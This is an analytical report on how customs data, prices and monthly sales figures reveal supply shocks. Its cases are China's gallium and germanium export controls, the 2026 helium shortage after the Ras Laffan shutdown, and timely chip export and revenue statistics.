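Mirror statistics can miss smuggled goods entirely if the false label stays on the cargo until it arrives. Levi Parker, the head of an American metals company, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. That is about 2.4 tonnes a year for one company, or an eighth of US consumption.

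### Prices on two sides of a border

By spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. Hart and Funaiole cite a record spot price of 1,850 dollars a kilogram for gallium outside China in April, more than triple the price at the start of 2025. A fivefold gap would put the Chinese price at around 370 dollars a kilogram.

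If companies could export freely, traders would buy gallium in China and sell it in Europe until the difference roughly equalled the cost of moving it:

*p*(Europe) − *p*(China) ≤ *t*

where *t* covers freight, taxes and other trading costs. The difference in April was nearly 1,500 dollars a kilogram, and freight costs only a tiny fraction of that. Most of the rest reflects how hard it is to get the metal out of China. This makes the gap a better indicator than either price alone, because a worldwide rise in demand would push up both.

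Prices can also react before exports fall. Buyers who expect a shortage order early, and holders of stock wait for higher offers. European gallium prices rose immediately after the announcement of 3 July 2023, while exports were still unrestricted. August was the first month under licensing, and with a 20-day lag its customs figures would have appeared on 20 September, 79 days after the announcement. Licensing also made it harder to rebuild stocks because each export needed a committed end user, according to the USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Traders could no longer buy gallium first and find customers later.

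Prices don't show how many tonnes are missing, though, and in such small markets a few anxious buyers can move prices. Quoted prices are still more informative than average values from customs data, which mix old contracts with new sales. Wachtmeister found that the average value of China's unwrought gallium exports fell by 19 per cent after the controls, while the European spot price rose by as much as 365 per cent.

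Most users can afford even the record price. At 1,850 dollars a kilogram, all the gallium that American companies consume in a year would cost about 35 million dollars. By contrast, Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* reports that a USGS study estimated a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could cost the US economy about 3.4 billion dollars in output.

### Could the United States import 575 tonnes in a month?

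S&P Global (2025) reported that US imports of "gallium and germanium-related materials" fell from 574.6 tonnes in December 2024 to 367.1 in February 2025. These figures cannot refer to the two metals alone, so they do not isolate the ban's effect on them.

For all of 2024, the USGS counts 11 tonnes of gallium metal, 152 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers and 32 tonnes of germanium in metal and dioxide. The total is 195 tonnes, an average of about 16 a month. The December figure is 35 times that average. S&P Global's figure for China's gallium exports in the same month, 402.4 tonnes, is just as implausible, since it equals almost six months of Chinese production.

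The likely explanation is broad customs codes. The USGS's *Germanium* (2025) shows that, until the end of 2024, the US tariff schedule put germanium oxides under the same number as zirconium dioxide, a common ingredient of ceramics. The international code for doped gallium arsenide wafers also includes silicon wafers. A change in imports of zirconium dioxide or silicon wafers could move the total for its code by far more than any change in imports of germanium or gallium.

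The monthly totals also overstate the fall. February 2025 had three fewer days than December, so the daily average fell by 29 per cent, while the monthly total fell by 36 per cent. The figures are poor evidence about the ban, and officials who used them to size a stockpile would buy far too much.

### Did American industry run short?

Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that the controls raised prices but did not reduce American industrial consumption. For gallium, they rely on USGS figures, which show consumption of 19.7 tonnes in 2022, 17.8 in 2023, 18.7 in 2024 and an estimated 19 in 2025. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025 despite the ban.

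But the consumption figure leaves out much of the gallium that American industry depends on, although Kumar and Kotasthane take it to include the gallium in wafers. The United States imported 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025, down from 424 tonnes in 2022. Gallium makes up 48 per cent of gallium arsenide by weight, so the 2025 imports contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, nearly three times the reported consumption. The rise in metal imports since 2022 replaced less than a tenth of the gallium lost through the fall in wafer imports.

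The controls probably don't explain most of that fall. More than four-fifths of it came in 2023, when licensing applied for only five months, and China had supplied less than 5 per cent of American wafer imports before then. Demand may have weakened instead. Still, the consumption figure stayed steady despite so large a change, so it is weak evidence that industry was unaffected.

The USGS has published no estimate of germanium consumption since 2021. Kumar and Kotasthane infer from recycling, earlier purchases and higher imports of germanium dioxide that consumption held up. They also suggest that the government drew on its reserve, but in 2023 the USGS stopped reporting changes in that reserve. Imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, and in May to July they were 76 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the Silverado Policy Accelerator's *U.S. Imports of Germanium*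 (2025). Fibre makers use the dioxide and lens makers use the metal, so plentiful dioxide would not have directly helped lens makers. In an April 2025 survey, US manufacturers reported acute shortages, particularly of germanium.

Hart and Funaiole argued in May 2026 that access to Chinese gallium remained constrained after the truce. They cited prices, customs data and two suppliers. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, had received no permits to export them to American customers. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier of gallium, said that a lack of scrap was limiting its growth.

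The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one describes consumption up to 2025 and the other describes access to Chinese metal into 2026. Companies that have bought ahead can keep consuming for some time after deliveries stop. In November 2024, just before the ban, China's share of US gallium arsenide imports jumped to 79 per cent. Steady consumption can also hide a shortage if demand is growing, because consumption figures leave out metal that companies wanted but could not get. American industry probably got through 2025 without a general stoppage, though at a higher cost and with some users in difficulty. The data do not support the stronger claim that consumption of both metals was unaffected.

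Even with better annual totals, officials would still need to know each user's days of stock, unfilled orders and delivery times, separately for gallium metal, gallium arsenide wafers, germanium metal and germanium dioxide. They would also need to know how many export licences China had refused or left pending. The Commerce Department asked chip users similar questions about stocks and orders in 2021, and it would have far fewer companies to ask about gallium and germanium.

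### Lists, stockpiles and tracing

Old data do little harm to a list of critical minerals. China has dominated gallium production for years, so a list based on figures from 2018 to 2021 would still include gallium. Such lists help governments decide which new sources to fund, but these sources take time to develop. Hart and Funaiole expect the gallium projects backed by the US government to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest.

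Stockpiling depends much more on timing. In June 2023, the month before China announced licensing, gallium cost about 240 dollars a kilogram in China, and a year's supply for American industry, 19 tonnes, would have cost less than five million dollars. By April 2026 the same amount would have cost seven times as much and equalled two years of primary production outside China. Project Vault, the 12-billion-dollar American effort to stockpile strategic minerals, can easily afford the gallium, but large purchases in a tight market could worsen the shortage for other buyers. Officials can use annual figures to decide how much to store, but they should watch the price gap and customs data to decide when to buy.

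Tracing suppliers is harder, because the rules give some companies more reason to do it than others. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, as adopted, requires certain large manufacturers, including makers of advanced chips and data-transmission equipment, to assess their supply of strategic raw materials at least every three years. The assessment must map where the materials are mined, processed or recycled. Three years is a long time between assessments when a supplier can lose its licence suddenly, but these maps would show which European companies depend on the same Chinese refinery.

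The US conflict-minerals rules of 2010 make listed companies investigate the origin of their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, but US law has no close equivalent for gallium or germanium. It also lets companies buy Chinese gallium even when China forbids the sale, so a buyer whose supplier has rerouted the metal may prefer not to ask where it came from. Recycling makes the metals' origin harder to trace, because recyclers melt scrap from many wafers together.

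China's rules require the most detailed tracing. Exporters must tell the commerce ministry who will use the metal and for what, and sellers who fail to check can be prosecuted if the metal ends up in the United States. The ministry therefore probably knows more about which foreign factories depend on Chinese gallium than the factories' host governments do.

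## The helium shortage of 2026

The helium shortage of 2026 began with a war, whereas export controls restricted supplies of gallium and germanium. On 2 March Iranian drone strikes shut down the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar, which produced about a third of the world's helium. Import statistics had already shown how heavily Taiwan's chip makers depended on Qatar, but outsiders could not find out how long the companies' helium stocks would last.

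### What helium does in a fab

Helium conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Fabs blow it behind wafers to cool them during etching, and use it to find leaks, flush machines and carry other gases into them. TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) lists EUV lithography among helium's other uses, and cites a press report that helium makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost of making a wafer. Surya Iyer, president of the American chip maker Polar, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in a fab use helium, according to 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026).

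Neon could replace helium in some uses, but the physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that it might cost 10,000 times as much. World output in 2025 was 0.8 million cubic metres of neon and 190 million of helium, according to the US Geological Survey's annual chapter (Goodin, in *Helium and Rare Gases*). Chip makers use about a quarter of the helium, or nearly 50 million cubic metres, so there is far too little neon to replace it.

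Suppliers ship helium over long distances as an extremely cold liquid, which slowly warms and boils away. Richard Brook, a helium consultant, says that this limits chip makers to storing about six weeks' supply (Tom's Hardware's *Air Liquide opens Taiwan factory as helium shortage tightens around chip makers*). The research firm IDTechEx cites losses of about 1 per cent a day from storage containers. At that rate, a fab that kept 60 days' supply would lose 0.6 days' worth every day, and would have to buy 60 per cent more helium than it used. Some chip makers reportedly hold more than 60 days' supply, so they presumably recapture the gas that boils off or store helium in other ways. Underground caverns can hold much more, but they need the right geology.

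Like gallium, helium is a by-product. It comes mostly from natural gas production. Producers sell much of it under long-term contracts to industrial gas companies such as Linde and Air Liquide, which supply the fabs. The terms are usually private. Goodin gives a base price of about 12 dollars per cubic metre for 2025, but producers added surcharges, so even the published price is not what buyers paid.

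### From the strikes to the American designation

After war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel at the end of February, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. The state company QatarEnergy stopped production on 2 March and declared force majeure two days later, which released it from its delivery contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that further strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that would take years to repair and cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 per cent. That cut is less than 5 per cent of world supply, so most of the shortage came from the shutdown and the closed strait, and how long the shortage lasted depended mainly on the war.

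On 16 June an unnamed source told Reuters that the undamaged plants could be back at full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). But Qatar's gas exports were still severely disrupted in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026).

Other governments began to protect their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them on 10 July with immediate effect. China's commerce ministry said the country is a major importer and needed to secure its domestic supply (MOFCOM, 2026). The ban probably removed little helium from the world market, because China produces only about 3 million cubic metres a year and imports well over 85 per cent of what it uses, according to most estimates cited in Trivium China's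 *Beyond export controls*. The ban mattered more as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last, as Hsiao (2026) interpreted it in *China's temporary helium export ban*.

Asian chip makers turned to the United States, the largest producer. By mid-July it was the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). 凤凰网 reported in October that US exports had risen by 70 per cent since the war began. Measured against the 38 million cubic metres exported in 2025, that rise would add about 27 million a year, more than two-fifths of Qatar's normal output. Suppliers were also drawing down reserves in underground caverns, so exports may not stay that high.

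On 23 October, almost eight months after Ras Laffan shut down, the US energy secretary designated helium a critical material. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026) gives chipmaking as a main reason and attributes constraints on American production to limited refining capacity and slow permits. The designation makes more federal financing available to producers and commits the government to closer monitoring, according to St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026).

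### Does the 88 per cent refer to helium?

*Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent in 2021. The article appeared in July 2026, but its figures cover trade from before the war.

These figures are for international customs code 2804.29, which covers every rare gas except argon. Some countries add digits to the code to separate the gases. *Rare gases (excl. argon)*, from the British tax authority HMRC, lists one code for helium and another for neon, krypton and xenon. China's export ban also uses a code for helium alone, 2804290010, according to *中国によるヘリウムの臨時輸出禁止措置について* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC. Japan's export schedule has a single code for all these gases (Japan Tariff Association's *web EXPORT STATISTICAL* (2026)).

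The broad code probably makes Taiwan's dependence look smaller than it was. Producers extract neon, krypton and xenon from air, while Qatar is known for helium from natural gas. If all of Qatar's shipments were helium, its share of Taiwan's helium imports would be

*h* = *q* / (1 − *n*)

where *q* is Qatar's share of the whole category and *n* the share of the category that is not helium. With *q* at 88 per cent, *n* can be at most 12 per cent, so Qatar supplied between 88 and 100 per cent of the helium.

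The same correction makes the increase look smaller. In 2022 Taiwan imported 230 million dollars' worth of these gases, of which Qatar supplied 128 million (56 per cent) and China about 42 million, according to the trade database OEC. But at the American base price for 2025, all the helium China produces in a year would be worth only about 36 million dollars, so much of what it sold to Taiwan was probably other gases. If China sold Taiwan only other gases, Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports was already at least 68 per cent in 2022.

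The broad code could also have caused a false alarm in July. An official in Taipei who saw that China supplied 18 per cent of the category in 2022 might have expected the Chinese ban to cut off a large part of Taiwan's helium. The ban did not apply to neon, krypton or xenon, which the code also covers.

### What became known, and when

| Date in 2026 | Day of the stoppage | What the public could learn |
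|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1 | Ras Laffan has stopped production |
| 8 April | 38 | Taiwanese chip makers have been facing shortages |
| 13 April | 43 | Taiwan's imports are shifting from Qatar to the United States |
| 28 April | 58 | Japan's imports from Qatar fell by 81 per cent in March |
| 15 July | 136 | The United States is the top source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |

The entry for 8 April comes from the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, which said its members began to face shortages in the third week of the war (Bruyas, 2026, *Taiwan's chip sector calls for strategic helium stockpiles*). The next entry refers to a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in the blog post *Taiwan Helium Imports Rapidly Shift From Qatar To U.S* (2026).

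Japan's customs figures for March had a lag of 28 days. *Japan's helium imports from Qatar drop as war chokes supply* (Yoshida and Stapczynski, 2026) reports that total helium imports rose by 39 per cent from a year earlier because of a surge in American deliveries. If Qatar had supplied its usual share of nearly 40 per cent in March 2025, imports from everywhere else must have roughly doubled. An automatic alarm set to detect a fall in total imports would have missed the drop in imports from Qatar.

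A chip maker with six weeks of helium in stock and no deliveries after 2 March would have run out on 12 April, 16 days before these figures appeared. Most reported stocks were larger. TrendForce cites press reports from early April that South Korea had secured about four months' supply of chip-grade helium and that TSMC held more than two months' supply. Japan's economy ministry expected existing inventories to last through early May, which was only days after the March trade data came out.

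In the earlier formula, *P* is 31 days and *L* is 28. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated that disruption would last at least two months after the strait reopened, which is a rough guide to *R*. The required stock cover is then about 120 days, which South Korea's reported stock would just meet and TSMC's might not. But QatarEnergy announced the stoppage, so nobody had to wait for customs data to learn of it. The customs data were useful for checking whether replacement helium was arriving.

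### Stocks, recycling, contracts and containers

The reported stock figures are hard to compare. South Korea's four-month figure may include helium that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered, which would explain why it exceeds Brook's six-week limit. A week earlier, officials had promised only that stocks would last until at least June (*Helium stocks of South Korea's chipmakers to last until June, sources say* (2026)). SK hynix told Reuters in March that it had enough helium in stock, but it and Samsung later declined to discuss their stocks with the *New York Times*. Even Air Liquide was still assessing how much its customers held, according to Tom's Hardware.

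Recycling rates can change stock cover more than the size of the tank. If a fab has enough helium for *S* days without recycling, and recovers a share *r* of what it uses, its stock lasts

*S* / (1 − *r*) days,

ignoring losses in storage. TSMC reportedly recovers 80 to 90 per cent at its leading fabs. Ten days' worth of helium would last 50 days at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one. An official who learned only that TSMC had "two months" would also need to know whether the company had already allowed for recycling. The rate at one company's best fabs is a poor guide to others, since DW describes helium recycling as still in its infancy.

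Contract terms determined which buyers went short. Airgas, an American distributor owned by Air Liquide, announced cuts of 50 per cent for some customers. In China, most suppliers of the purest helium stopped quoting spot prices so that they could serve long-term customers first, according to Sinica Podcast. Once sellers do that, any published price applies to a market in which few people can buy. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders could not tell which fabs had priority.

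Customs data also do not cover containers in transit. Kornbluth estimated that suppliers would have to reposition about 200 specialised helium containers, each worth about a million dollars, from the Gulf region. Cargoes already at sea on 2 March could still arrive weeks later, so import figures for March would understate the loss. Helium could also run short after Qatar restarted if the empty containers were in the wrong place.

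### Did the output of AI chips fall?

There is no sign that the helium shortage disrupted chip production. Ten weeks into the shortage, Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. At the end of July, chip makers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutting down, although one of Polar's three helium suppliers had restricted its deliveries.

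None of this evidence is specific to AI accelerators, and chip makers had reason to reassure investors. But a serious stoppage at TSMC or the HBM makers would have been hard to hide for eight months. Samsung is based in South Korea, the country most worried about Qatari helium, yet it increased shipments of its newest HBM in the second quarter. The shortage may still have slowed growth a little, but nobody could detect this without knowing how many chips the fabs would otherwise have made.

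Chip makers kept their helium largely because they could pay more than other users. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain analyst at Moody's, gives the same explanation in Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, and adds that storage caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Without Qatar, the world would still produce about 127 million cubic metres a year, more than two and a half times what chip makers use. Spot prices had tripled by October, but if helium makes up at most 1 per cent of the cost of a wafer, the increase adds no more than 2 per cent to that cost. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point.

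This also explains how the Taiwanese association could report shortages while output held up. Its members may have received less than they ordered and made up the difference from stocks, recycling or expensive spot purchases. The association was asking the government for a strategic reserve at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

### A dependence already on record

Better data would have helped governments in March and April, when they needed to know which fabs would run out of helium first. The dependence was already known. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned in January 2023 that a sudden helium shock could do significant damage, according to DW, and Trivium China counts the 2026 shortage as the fifth major one in two decades. South Korea set out to diversify its supply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a shortage of neon and helium in 2022, according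 to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. In 2025 it still bought about 65 per cent of its imported helium from Qatar.

On 12 March, ten days after the shutdown, Taiwan's industrial development agency said that no single region could affect the island's helium supply, because companies could also buy from countries such as Australia and the United States (Taipei Times (2026)). This was an odd claim, since Taiwan had bought at least 88 per cent of its helium from one place the year before, but other sellers did exist and Taiwan switched to them. An import share shows where a country buys, but not how quickly it could buy elsewhere or at what price.

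Chip makers had some reason to rely on Qatar for helium, since each could save money by buying there. The largest also protected themselves with stocks, recycling and other contracts. A national helium reserve would mainly have protected smaller fabs, hospitals and laboratories, which can't outbid TSMC. Taiwan had no such reserve, although it required 11 days' stock of natural gas.

In the United States, the rules for compiling official lists of critical materials kept helium off them. The Geological Survey listed helium as a critical mineral in 2018 but later dropped it because domestic supply seemed secure. An earlier Energy Department list left it out because helium is used to make chips but does not end up in them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Energy Department finalizes critical materials list*. More frequent statistics would not have changed either decision. Because American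 companies buy most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, a helium shortage there could have hurt them even if domestic supply was secure. The government also finished selling its helium reserve in 2024, under a law passed in 2013.

The move to American supply has replaced one dependence with another. Wyoming produces about 20 per cent of the world's helium, according to Marketplace. That is nearly half of US output, and most of it comes from a single plant. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can already see in their customs data how much helium they buy from the United States, and they could ask their suppliers how much of it comes from that plant.

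## Monthly sales and trade figures from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

Japan took 28 days to publish the helium figures for March 2026, which is quick for customs data. Some chip figures come out much sooner. South Korea publishes export figures for the first ten days of each month about a day after that period ends, and TSMC reports each month's revenue by the tenth of the next. Both are free to read, but they are sums of money, so they change with prices, holidays and exchange rates as well as with the supply of chips.

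### How soon the figures appear

| Figure | Period | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's exports, first 10 days | 1–10 November 2026 | 11 November | 1 day |
| South Korea's exports, first 20 days | 1–20 November 2026 | 23 November | 3 days |
| South Korea's exports, full month | November 2026 | 1 December | 1 day |
| TSMC's revenue | October 2026 | 10 November | 10 days |
| World chip sales | October 2026 | 4 December | 34 days |
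| US foreign trade | Any month | Early in the second month after | About 35 days |

Taiwan requires every listed company to report its monthly revenue by the tenth of the following month. The rule covers server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta as well as TSMC, so outsiders can follow two stages of the AI supply chain with little delay. They can also add up three months of figures to get quarterly revenue before the quarterly accounts come out. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was known on 8 October, a week before the company presented its results, and was 2.3 per cent above the average analyst forecast, according to *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026). Only the quarterly accounts break revenue down by process generation, which is needed to estimate chip output.

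Figures for world chip sales take longer to appear because many companies contribute. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, compiles them, and the American industry group SIA publishes them. According to TrendForce's *SIA Semiconductor Sales Amount* (2026), 49 member companies send their monthly sales to regional agents, who add them up and remove the company names before passing them on.

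Private sellers publish data sooner. The 22 April edition of TechInsights' *Semiconductor Analytics* (2026) covered the week ending 17 April, though some of its analysis is for subscribers only. Hourly prices for renting AI accelerators are available even sooner, because the big cloud companies post them on their websites in real time. Carpinelli and colleagues consider these prices useful for judging supply and demand, but note that large customers often negotiate their own terms.

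### One month in South Korea

On 11 November 2026 South Korea's customs service put exports for the first ten days of the month at 33.5 billion dollars. Chips made up 49.7 per cent of that, or about 16.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets First 10-Day November Export Record as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) put chip exports through the 20th at 38.47 billion dollars, 294.4 per cent more than a year earlier. On 1 December, Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) reported chip exports of 62.98 billion dollars for the whole month, up 264.9 per cent.

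The 20-day figure could have predicted the month's chip exports with an error of around a tenth. Sixteen of the month's 23 working days had passed, and scaling up by working days gives 55.3 billion dollars, which is 12 per cent too low because exporters ship more towards the end of a month. Comparing with the same days of the previous year avoids that problem. Chip exports in November 2025 were about 17.3 billion dollars, and applying the 20-day growth rate of 294.4 per cent gives 68.1 billion, which is 8 per cent too high because growth in the last ten days was only about 226 per cent. Both calculations assume that the customs service and the trade ministry count chips in the same way. An error of this size is small beside the month's growth of 265 per cent, but it could easily hide the loss of one medium-sized plant.

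The number of working days also differs from year to year. South Korea counts a Saturday as half a day, which gives 23 days for November 2026 and 22.5 for November 2025. If exports grew by *g*, and the month had *D*₁ working days this year and *D*₀ last year, then

growth per working day = (1 + *g*) × *D*₀/*D*₁ − 1

Total exports grew by 100.2 per cent, and the formula reduces this to about 96 per cent, the daily rate that the ministry reported.

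The adjustment matters much more when a long holiday falls in a different month from the year before. In 2025 the Chuseok harvest festival fell in October, which left 20 working days, against 22 in the same month of 2026. Exports in October 2026 grew by 93.9 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, but by about 76 per cent per working day. Export growth therefore rose a good deal from October to November, though the unadjusted figures show only a slight rise.

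Chip exports set a record in November, but per working day they were about 2 per cent lower than in September. The previous record, 60.3 billion dollars, was set in September 2026, which had only 21.5 working days because Chuseok fell in that month.

### Prices and exchange rates

A rise in the value of exports combines a change in price with a change in quantity:

1 + *v* = (1 + *p*)(1 + *q*)

where *v*, *p* and *q* are the growth rates of value, price and quantity. If the average price of South Korea's chips had tripled in a year, growth of 265 per cent in value would mean only 22 per cent more chips.

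*韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) gives contract prices for one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5 DRAM. The price rose from 45 dollars in July to 48 in September and 51 in November. Between September and November it rose by 6 per cent, while the value of chip exports rose by 4 per cent. If all exported chips had followed this price, the quantity would have fallen slightly. But the price of NAND flash fell by 8 per cent in November alone, and makers sell HBM under separate contracts, so nobody can calculate the number of chips from the monthly total without knowing the mix of chip types.

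Figures for buyers' spending have the same weakness. The five largest cloud companies invested $181 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $33 billion more than in the first. The analyst Claus Aasholm, in Evertiq's *Semiconductor supply chain on the edge?* (2026), thinks most of the increase went to higher memory prices for projects already under way. He also attributes $75 billion of the quarter's $100 billion rise in world chip sales to memory. An official who used investment to measure new computing capacity would have overestimated the amount added.

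The exchange rate also distorts Taiwan's figures. TSMC's revenue in October was 586.89 billion Taiwan dollars, 59.7 per cent more than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) converts this to 17.88 billion US dollars, a rate of about 32.8 to one. A year earlier the rate was about 30.7, so revenue grew by only about 49 per cent in US dollars, the currency TSMC uses for its forecasts.

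The same effect can mislead anyone who checks whether TSMC is on course for the quarter. The company expected revenue of 52.3 to 54.3 billion US dollars, assuming a rate of 31.8 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. At that rate, October revenue was almost 35 per cent of the midpoint, based on the figures in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026). At a rate of 32.8, it was 33.5 per cent, almost exactly one month's share of the quarter.

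### Averages that hide a sudden change

The world sales figure for a month is really the average of that month and the two before it. If *x* stands for actual monthly sales, the published figure is

*S*ₜ = (*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂)/3

World chip sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 517.7 billion dollars, according to *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). A third of that is 172.6 billion, the same figure SIA published as sales for September.

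Taking a three-month average smooths out the jump in many companies' sales at the end of a quarter, but it also makes the figures slower to show a sudden fall. Suppose sales had been steady at 180 billion dollars a month and a disaster then halved them. The first figure published for the period after the disaster would be 150 billion, a fall of 17 per cent instead of 50, and it would appear five weeks after the month ended.

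Subtracting one published figure from the next recovers some of what the average hides:

*S*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁ = (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₃)/3

Global semiconductor sales averaged 182.69 billion dollars a month over the three months to October, according to IT之家's *SIA & WSTS：全球半导体产业连续 20 个月扩张，10 月销售额环比增长 5.9%* (2026). That average is 10.1 billion above September's, so actual sales in October were about 30 billion higher than in July. These two averages don't show whether October's sales were higher or lower than September's.

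Revisions are a smaller concern. SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 15.8% from Q2 to Q3* (2025) put September 2025 sales at 69.5 billion dollars. A year later, EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) gave the figure as 69.93 billion, 0.6 per cent higher. South Korea's first figures are also preliminary, but a small correction would matter little when exports have more than tripled.

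### Which code covers an AI accelerator?

No six-digit HS code covers only AI hardware, which limits how much trade figures by product can improve on totals. The code also depends on how fully the goods are assembled when they cross a border.

| Product | Usual HS code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 8542.32 | All other memory chips |
| Packaged accelerator | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and appliances |
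| Accelerator on a circuit board | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Computer parts of many kinds, and graphics cards for games |
| AI server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and many desktop computers |

The US government faced this problem when it imposed its tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, and had to define them by computing performance and memory bandwidth as well as by tariff code. Customs forms do not normally record either measure, so older trade data cannot be sorted this way.

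South Korea's monthly release groups products differently but has a similar problem. Computer exports grew by 410.3 per cent in November 2026 to 7.13 billion dollars, mainly because of solid-state drives for data centres, which consist largely of flash memory. The same memory counts as a semiconductor if a company exports it as a chip and as a computer if it exports it in a drive, so the chip figure alone understates how much South Korea earns from memory.

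Assembly in a third country causes double counting as well. In an invented example, South Korea sells $3,000 of HBM to Taiwan, where a company packages it into an accelerator worth $25,000. A factory in Mexico puts the accelerator into a server and exports the server to the United States, with the accelerator accounting for $30,000 of the price. The three countries together record $58,000 of exports, under three different codes, for equipment worth $30,000. US import records would usually name Mexico as the origin. An American official could then conclude that the United States depended less on Taiwan than before, although a stoppage at TSMC would still halt the factory in Mexico.

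National investment figures avoid the double counting but are no more specific. Carpinelli and colleagues find that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of that equipment was imported.

### The shutdown of autumn 2025

All these figures can be delayed if the office that publishes them closes. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which jointly publish the US trade data, stopped releasing it.

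| Month | Planned release | Actual release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 7 October | 19 November | 80 days |
| September 2025 | 4 November | 11 December | 72 days |
| October 2025 | 4 December | 8 January 2026 | 69 days |

Customs officers kept recording shipments during the shutdown, so the bottleneck was the staff who process and publish the records. The delay continued after the government reopened because the statisticians had to work through the backlog in order. The October figures came out 57 days after the reopening and were still five weeks late.

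In the earlier formula for stock cover, adding 43 days to *L* adds 43 days to the stock a user needs. A company that held 60 days of parts and relied on US trade data for warning could have run out before the August figures came out.

SIA published world sales for September 2025 on 3 November, during the shutdown, and South Korea and Taiwan reported as usual. Analysts could use mirror statistics in place of the missing American import records. This works well for memory shipped directly from South Korea, but less well for servers from Mexico. For goods that the United States exports, it works only if the buyers' countries publish promptly. A government could prepare for the next shutdown by choosing in advance which partner series to use for each product, and comparing them with its own data while both are available.

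### The memory shortage as a test

Demand caused the shortage of memory chips in 2025 and 2026. There was no strike or export ban to give early notice of it, so it is a fairer test of these figures than the helium and Nexperia cases, which were in the news before they could appear in any statistics.

Prices moved first, with the contract price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older type of DRAM, rising from 1.35 dollars in March 2025 to 1.65 in April and 6.30 in September. This was an ambiguous signal because makers were phasing out DDR4 and customers were buying up the last of it. The spot price of the newer DDR5 more than doubled between September and November, which was a clearer warning.

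South Korea's chip exports followed about two months later. Their annual growth was 22 per cent in September and 25 per cent in October, about the same as in the summer. It rose to 39 per cent in November, which was published on 1 December, and to 103 per cent in January 2026. Anyone who waited for exports to double would have learned of the shortage on 1 February, roughly five months after DDR5 prices began to climb.

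World semiconductor sales figures gave almost no warning of the rise in memory prices in 2025. Monthly sales growth slowed from 7.0 per cent in September to 4.7 per cent in October, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor sales increase 4.7% month-to-month in October*, and to 3.5 per cent in November. SIA released the November figure on 9 January and reported rising demand across all major product categories (*Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 29.8% YoY in November* (2026)). The figures are three-month averages covering every kind of chip, which diluted the effect of rising memory prices. Monthly growth had reached 11 per cent by April 2026 (Design & Reuse, *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 11% Month-to-Month in April*), but by then buyers already knew about the price rise.

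TSMC's revenue did not help in tracking the memory market, because the company makes processors rather than memory. The shutdown delayed US trade figures, including those for September and October 2025, when DDR5 prices began to rise sharply.

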